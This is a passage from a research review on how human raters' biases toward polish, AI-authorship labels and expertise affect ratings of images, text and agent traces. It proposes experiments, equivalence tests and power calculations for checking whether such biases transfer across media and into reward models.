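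Professional training did not noticeably change how much more realistic people found human-made images than AI images (p = 0.469). The same test for credibility gave p = 0.021, which misses the threshold of 0.005 that Velásquez-Salamanca and colleagues had set. Their published averages also contain an error. AI images average 3.58 for realism overall, but 3.5 among professionals and 3.3 among everyone else, and an overall average can't be higher than both group averages. The sizes of the group differences in these ratings are therefore unreliable.

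The radiologists, who did not know that four fifths of the X-rays were synthetic, leaned strongly towards answering "real". Their expertise is in recognising disease, and a synthetic X-ray can show a disease convincingly. They detected 56.1% of the X-rays generated from text alone, but only 34.0% of those generated from text and a real X-ray of a healthy person.

A press release from the Radiological Society of North America, *Alarming New Study* (2026), describes a similar result with 17 radiologists. They first ranked the technical quality of X-rays without knowing that some were fake. When the researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 41% mentioned AI-generated images, which would be seven of the 17. Once they knew the set contained fakes, their average accuracy was 75%. Years of experience did not correlate with accuracy.

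Older studies of medical images found even less benefit from subject knowledge. In *Using a Visual Turing Test to Evaluate the Realism*, nine cardiologists judging heart scans did not do significantly better than guessing, and none had heard of GANs beforehand. In *MAM-E*, a radiologist with 30 years of experience scored 0.49 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5.

Exceptional skill at recognizing faces helps people spot AI-generated ones, but only partly. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* compared ordinary participants with super-recognizers, who score far above average on face recognition tests. Without training, super-recognizers caught only 41% of the synthetic faces, while two ordinary groups caught 30% and 31%. About five minutes of training on typical flaws, with feedback, improved both kinds of participant by a similar amount. This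 suggests that skill with faces and knowledge of AI flaws contribute separately, and that a developer can quickly teach raters some of that knowledge.

### Do online volunteers overstate the bias of professional raters?

Many of the image findings come from people recruited online, so one might expect professional raters to be less biased. This is easier to test if "professional" is clearly defined. Someone paid to rate AI answers every day will be used to AI output but may know little about the subject or about writing, while an expert hired for one project may know the subject well but have seen little AI output.

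For authenticity judgments, the claim is plausible for people used to AI output and has weaker support for visual professionals. The radiologists' results show that subject specialists can lean strongly towards answering "real". The claim has no support yet for perceived trustworthiness, because none of these studies asked specialists how trustworthy a synthetic face looked.

The evidence on preferences between written answers is mixed. SciArena's voters gave length little weight, while ResearchQA's gave it a lot. The trained writers differed sharply from general readers, but this may reflect their own bias against AI style. It would therefore be a mistake to predict professionals' ratings by scaling down a bias measured in volunteers by a fixed amount.

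Replacing experts with AI judges may also bring back the preferences of non-experts. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 language models with human raters on 20 datasets. On graded scales, every model's scores correlated more closely with non-experts' scores than with experts'. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts and models both rely on surface features. But the datasets differ in their tasks as well as their raters, so the experts may have judged material that was harder for the models. On SciArena, the best AI judge agreed with the voting researchers' choices 65.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

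### If expertise helps only with content

Suppose expertise makes raters better at judging content but doesn't change first impressions or label effects. None of these studies tested this directly, because none varied an AI-authorship label among experts. In the model of a rating as a sum, such expertise would raise the weight of quality (a) but not the weight of a surface feature (b). Extra viewing time might do the same. In an invented example, b is 0.4 for everyone, while a is 0.5 for lay raters and 1.5 for experts.

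| Invented comparison with a plain answer | Polished answer wins, lay raters | Polished answer wins, experts |
|---|---|---|
| Polished answer has one correct claim fewer | 48% | 25% |
| Both answers are equally correct | 60% | 60% |

Experts would be less likely to miss errors in a polished answer, but the polish would still sway their ratings. A developer comparing two strong models, whose answers are often about equally good, would then gain little from hiring experts and would still need to control for length and formatting.

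Hiding the labels may not prevent label effects in raters who are used to AI output. Raters like Russell and colleagues' frequent users could often work out which answer came from a person. If they also valued human work more, then even in a blind comparison they could show a larger bias than volunteers who can't tell the difference.

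## Experiments that would test the transfer

None of the experiments discussed so far had the same people rate images, written answers and agents' work, so a difference between media could also come from the raters, the question or the topic. One main experiment could rule out these alternatives, three follow-ups could test what causes a bias, and a last experiment could test whether reward models learn it.

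### One brief in three media

Raters can only make mistakes about items that have something to check, which rules out portraits. Each task could instead start from a brief with ten requirements for a meeting room, such as twenty chairs in four rows and a screen to the left of the door. Raters would judge a picture of the room, written instructions for the staff, and the trace of an agent booking the room on a practice website.

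Raters see two outputs for the same brief in the same medium and choose the one that follows the brief better. Every rater does this in all three media, in random order. The outputs vary in three ways:

- An output meets all ten requirements or breaks one.
- Its presentation is polished or plain.
- Its label tells the rater that a person made it or that AI did.

The experimenter varies polish and correctness independently, so a polished output is as likely to be wrong as a plain one. AI makes every output, including those labelled as human-made, so the labels are unrelated to quality. The experimenter has to tell raters afterwards that the human labels were false. The EEG experiment on faces also varied who or what really made the faces, which here would require a second set of outputs made by humans. In half of the comparisons, both outputs have the AI label, as in ordinary preference data.

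### Polished but wrong, plain but correct

If raters chose the polished picture 80% of the time, but every polished picture also followed the brief, they might care about the brief, the polish or both. To separate the two, the experimenter also has to pair polished pictures that break the brief with plain ones that follow it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correct output wins 80% of its comparisons when it is the polished one and 60% when it is the plain one. Applying the inverse of the S-shaped function σ to these shares gives 1.39 and 0.41. In the additive rating model, the first number is a + b and the second is a − b, so a is 0.90 and b is 0.49. The ratio b/a is 0.55, so polish offsets about half the effect of a broken requirement.

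Comparing two equally correct outputs, only one of them polished, can test this model. With b at 0.49, the polished output should win 62% of the comparisons. If it won many more, polish would matter more when there is no error to find, and a simple sum would not describe the ratings well.

### Changing polish without changing correctness

For the pictures, the experimenter can build a 3D model of the room and render it twice, once with photographic light and textures and once in flat colours, so both versions show the same chairs in the same places. For the text, an editor can write the same ten statements twice, at equal length, once in smooth, confident sentences and once in clumsy but clear ones. People who don't know the purpose of the experiment then check every version against its brief.

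*RM-Bench* (2024), a test for reward models, is one source of ready-made text. It pairs correct answers with ones from the same language model that contain subtle errors. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), it has about 1,330 prompts, each with three correct and three wrong answers in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with formatting. The detailed answers are also longer, so comparing the styles can't separate the effect of length from the effect of detail.

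Agents' work is harder to control, because an instruction to change an agent's tone can also change what it does. *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) built 1,000 pairs of agent trajectories from simulated customer service, giving the two agents in each pair different instructions so that one should do better on a single criterion. A program separately checked whether each agent had completed its task, and panels of three people judged some of the pairs.

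| Criterion that differed | Pairs where most judges picked the intended agent | Pairs where only the intended agent completed the task | Pairs where only the other agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendliness | 45 of 50 | 29 of 355 | 23 of 355 |
| Clarity | 31 of 50 | 40 of 316 | 14 of 316 |
| Solving the problem | 34 of 50 | 49 of 329 | 9 of 329 |

Friendliness is the best trait to use as polish here, because people noticed it and it made little difference to task success. Clarity is less suitable, because the clearer agents also completed more tasks.

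Chang and colleagues asked their judges only about the criterion that differed, so the study doesn't show whether a friendly manner makes people think that an agent solved the problem. Their material could be used to test this, because in 303 of the friendliness pairs, both agents completed the task or both failed. If raters had to say which agent in each of these pairs had solved the customer's problem, and they chose the friendlier one more often, that would suggest a bias.

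The main experiment also needs pairs in which the friendlier agent failed and the other succeeded, but there are only 23. Getting 200 would mean generating about 3,100 friendliness pairs, which would cost about $75 at the published 2.4 cents per pair. The experimenter should also choose easier tasks. Only about a quarter of the agents' runs succeeded, so most pairs with equal outcomes must be two failures.

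The choices are likely to be noisy, because two judges comparing the same pair agreed only 68% of the time on average. The six judges also worked at the researchers' company.

### Making polish equally noticeable

A photographic picture and a flat one may differ much more obviously than two versions of a paragraph. If polish then had a larger effect on image ratings, the cause might be the experimenter's choice of versions. To prevent this, the experimenter can run a pretest in which a separate group sees polished and plain versions of the same correct output and says which looks more polished. If 95% choose correctly for pictures but only 75% for text, the experimenter revises the versions until the share is about the same for images, text and agent behaviour, say 85%. The pretest should allow the same viewing time as the main experiment.

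The experimenter should make the errors equally serious across media, but not equally easy to find, because ease of finding errors is a real difference between media and belongs in *a*. To check that the errors are equally serious, the experimenter can point out each broken requirement to another group and ask whether they would send the work back.

Matching polish in this way will show whether equally noticeable polish has the same effect in each medium, but not how large the bias typically is in practice. Real image generators may differ from one another in polish more than real language models do, so the typical bias could be larger for images even if b/a were the same.

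### One question and one rating format

The rating method can also affect the result. In Popp, Keck and colleagues, *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, 20 people assessed the same eight texts by four AI models. Each person used one of four methods: a five-point scale, yes-or-no questions, a choice between two texts, or a choice of the best and worst of four. The comparison also included interviews and written comments. GPT-4 came first with every method that produced a ranking, but Luminous-Base came second when people compared two texts and third with the other methods.

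This is weak evidence that the method changed the ranking, since only five people used each method. Popp and colleagues also report no correlation between the model rankings from two-way comparisons and those from best-and-worst choices. But the overall rankings they describe differ only in the order of the middle two models, which would give a correlation of 0.67 on Kendall's tau, the measure they used.

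Participants took 61 minutes on average to compare every pair of texts, against 26 minutes to rate them on the five-point scale, and some began to skim because the texts were repetitive. Raters who skim probably notice fewer errors, which lowers a and raises b/a. A study that used a scale for images and comparisons for text could therefore find a difference caused by the rating format rather than the media. The main experiment should use the same question and format throughout, with sessions short enough that people keep reading.

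### The model and the comparison

The analysis extends the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(a × ΔQ + b × ΔS + g × ΔL + p)

ΔQ is the number of requirements that A meets minus the number that B meets. ΔS is 1 if only A is polished, −1 if only B is, and 0 otherwise. ΔL is 1 if only A has the AI label, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise, and g is the weight of the label. The term p accounts for any tendency to choose the output on the left. Each medium has its own a, b and g.

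A mixed-effects model lets these weights vary around their averages from rater to rater and from brief to brief. Otherwise, 40 choices by one person who loves polish would count as if they came from 40 people.

The main result for text is

R = (b/a for text) / (b/a for images)

with a similar R for agents' work. If R is 1, polish is worth the same number of requirements in both media. The same calculation with g in place of b compares the label bias. If b is positive for images and negative for text, even the weakest claim of transfer fails. If a is close to zero in one medium, the researcher should compare a and b separately instead of relying on R.

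### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose a small study finds that polish raises an output's share of choices by 10 percentage points for images and 12 for text, with 200 comparisons in each condition. The 95% confidence interval for the 2-point difference runs from about −12 to 16 points. The difference is not significant, but the effect on text could be more than twice that on images. If researchers treated a non-significant difference as proof of transfer, smaller studies would be more likely to "prove" it.

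Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and nearly all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result. He recommends an equivalence test. The researcher first chooses the largest difference in either direction that would not matter, then runs a one-sided test against each of these two limits. Both tests are significant at the 5% level when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the limits.

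In one of his examples, an earlier study had found that people judged moral offences more harshly after seeing organic food. A replication with 184 people found average ratings of 5.25 without the food and 5.22 with it on a seven-point scale. The published figures give a 90% interval for the difference of about −0.19 to 0.25, which lies within the limits of ±0.384, so the data rule out an effect of 0.384 or more in either direction.

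Lakens suggests that researchers without a better basis set the limits by the smallest effect their sample can detect. Here the intended use gives a better basis. If a developer used the image figure to correct polish bias in text ratings and R, the ratio of text bias to image bias, were 1.25, a fifth of the bias would remain. If R were 0.8, the correction would overshoot by a quarter. A developer who could accept errors of that size would set the limits at 0.8 and 1.25.

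| Invented estimate of R | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.88 to 1.15 | Supports transfer |
| 1.12 | 1.05 to 1.20 | Supports transfer, with a small real difference |
| 1.71 | 1.40 to 2.10 | Same direction, but not the same size |
| 1.10 | 0.75 to 1.60 | Undecided |

### How many ratings the experiment needs

The calculation is simplest when bias is measured in percentage points. For each medium, the experimenter compares how often raters choose the correct output when it is polished with how often they choose it when it is plain. Comparing two media therefore requires four cells, two for each medium.

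When choices are near 50%, a single choice has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the average of n independent choices has a variance of 0.25/n. The difference in bias between two media combines four such averages, so its variance is 4 × 0.25/n = 1/n and its standard error is √(1/n).

An experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% level when the difference is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. For a difference of 6 points, this gives

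2.80 × √(1/n) = 0.06, so n = (2.80 / 0.06)² ≈ 2,180 ratings per cell

Detecting a difference of 3 points takes (2.80 / 0.03)² ≈ 8,710 ratings per cell. Halving the difference quadruples the number of ratings needed. An equivalence test with limits of ±6 points needs about 2,380 ratings per cell if the biases are really the same.

These figures assume that every rating is independent. Someone who is swayed more by polished text than by polished pictures will show the same tendency in choice after choice. If each rater makes k choices in every cell, and the difference in bias between media has variance v from one rater to another, the number per cell becomes approximately

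n = (2.80 / 0.06)² × (1 + k × v)

If raters differ with a standard deviation of 15 points, v is 0.15² = 0.0225.

| Choices by each rater per cell | Ratings needed per cell | Raters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,420 | 485 |
| 20 | 3,160 | 158 |
| 50 | 4,630 | 93 |

With these numbers, an experiment with fewer than 49 raters cannot reach 80% power, however many choices each of them makes.

Ignoring repeated ratings by the same people can greatly underestimate how many ratings an experiment needs. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used real ratings of social media comments to simulate comparisons of two AI models. In the original data, the same people had rated comments in batches of 20. When the simulation kept these batches together, the number of ratings needed for a significant result rose from 500 to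 2,500 on four of eight measures and at least doubled on the others.

The experiment also needs more than 49 briefs if the difference in bias varies as much between briefs as between raters, and 200 would be safer. Anyone repeating the experiment should write new briefs, following the advice in *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*, because a result can depend on peculiarities of the original ones.

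The equivalence test on R needs more ratings because a and b are both uncertain. If the win rates are the invented 80% and 60% in both media and the true R is 1, the test needs about 4,030 independent comparisons per cell for an 80% chance of showing that R lies between 0.8 and 1.25. Widening the limits to 0.67 and 1.5 would reduce this to about 1,220, but a third of the bias could then remain after correction.

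Rating agents' work accounts for most of the cost. If a rater takes ten minutes to compare two traces, 8,060 comparisons take over 1,300 hours, not counting repeated ratings. A researcher with less money could compare image and text ratings first.

### A deadline or unlimited time

Each follow-up tests whether a bias changes by the same amount in different media, so it has eight cells for every two media, and the standard error becomes √(2/n). A follow-up with 8,710 ratings in total can therefore detect only a 12-point difference, whereas the main experiment can detect a 6-point difference with the same total.

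The first follow-up randomly assigns raters to a deadline or to unlimited time. Because reading takes longer than looking at a picture, the experimenter should measure how long pilot raters take in each medium and set the deadline at half that time. The analysis should compare everyone in the two groups, including people with unlimited time who hurry, because comparing slow raters with fast ones would again leave it unclear why the slow ones were slow.

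If extra time reduces b/a by a similar factor in all three media, this supports the strongest claim, that conditions affect the bias in the same way across media. If extra time halves b/a for text but does not change it for images, a finding about viewing time does not transfer from images to text, even if the biases were equal under the deadline.

### With and without a tool for checking

In the second follow-up, some raters can open evidence about each requirement. For images, this is a plan of the room with every object marked. For text, it is a reference sheet listing what the room needs. For agents' work, it is the website's record of the booking. The evidence doesn't include a verdict, because raters might simply follow it.

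One group of raters would have no checking tool, a second could use it when they liked, and a third would have to open it for both outputs before choosing. Recording how often the second group checks polished and plain outputs would show whether people check polished work less often.

The results would support transfer if the optional tool reduces b/a by a similar factor in each medium and raters neglect to check polished outputs to a similar degree. They would count against transfer if the tool works for text but not for agents' work. In that case, the compulsory group helps to explain the difference. If the bias in agents' work disappears when raters have to check, raters with the optional tool had not been checking enough. If the bias remains, raters either can't interpret the evidence or prefer polish despite the errors.

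### Experts and lay raters on the same items

The third follow-up needs briefs from a single trade, so that the same knowledge helps in every medium. In home wiring, for example, electricians and lay people could judge pictures of an installation, written instructions, and an agent's order for parts. Half of each group should be daily users of AI tools, because otherwise familiarity with AI output could be mistaken for knowledge of wiring.

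The effect of expertise transfers if it changes b/a by a similar factor in all three media. If electricians are less influenced by polish when rating written instructions but not when rating pictures, we can't use results from expert image raters to predict how experts will rate text. Comparing g between the groups would also show whether experts react differently to AI labels.

A handful of specialists is too few. If people in each group vary as much as in the earlier calculation, a study needs at least 25 electricians and 25 lay raters to detect even a 12-point difference, no matter how many items they judge.

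### Does a reward model learn the bias?

In the last experiment, a researcher takes one AI model that accepts both pictures and text and trains three copies of it as reward models. One copy learns from the image ratings, one from the text ratings and one from the ratings of agents' work, with equal numbers of comparisons. A control copy for each medium learns from the known correct answers instead of the raters' choices. If a control favours polish, that preference comes from the original model or the training method, so only the excess over the control comes from the raters. The researcher should repeat each training run several times, because random differences between runs could look like differences between media.

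The test uses new briefs and has to examine the scores, not just count which output wins. Suppose a reward model reproduces the invented b/a of 0.55 exactly. It will always score a plain correct output above a polished wrong one, because one requirement outweighs polish. *RM-Bench* counts such wins as "hard accuracy", so the model would score 100% on these comparisons despite its bias.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* measures skew as the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with more of a surface feature. This measure has the opposite problem, because even a tiny bias can produce a skew of 100% when the two versions differ only in that feature. Fitting the difference between two scores to ΔQ and ΔS avoids both problems because it gives the model's own a and b.

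*One Bias After Another* (2026), which tests length bias with maths answers, provides a suitable standard for saying that a bias has gone. Under this standard, length must cause no difference in reward when correctness is fixed. For polish, this means a b of about zero, which again requires an equivalence test. The experiment supports transfer if every model trained on raters' choices has a larger b/a than its control and the excess is similar in each medium. If the bias survives training on image ratings but not on text ratings, or grows in only one medium, a finding about human raters of images is not enough to predict the bias of a text reward model.

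A researcher can also test the text model on real answers. *BiasReducer* collected 1,000 pairs of answers to public users' questions in which the user preferred the shorter answer. The longer answer in each pair was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A model that always favoured short, plain answers would get every pair right, so the test also needs pairs in which users preferred the longer answer.

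The most practical check is to correct the text ratings using biases measured in the image ratings. *BA-DPO* (2026) describes a training method that gives each rater a separate bias coefficient for a chosen feature. Because the same people judged every medium, the researcher could set each person's coefficient from their image choices and then train a model on their text choices. If the bias transfers, the model should show little preference for polish. If the model still strongly favoured polish, or began to favour plain answers, the image coefficients would be the wrong size for text.

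Even a successful correction could leave or create other biases. In *BA-DPO*'s experiments, correcting for length did not remove the bias towards a second feature. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that once length no longer raises the reward, training may favour flattery or a confident tone instead. The researcher should therefore also measure these features before and after the correction.
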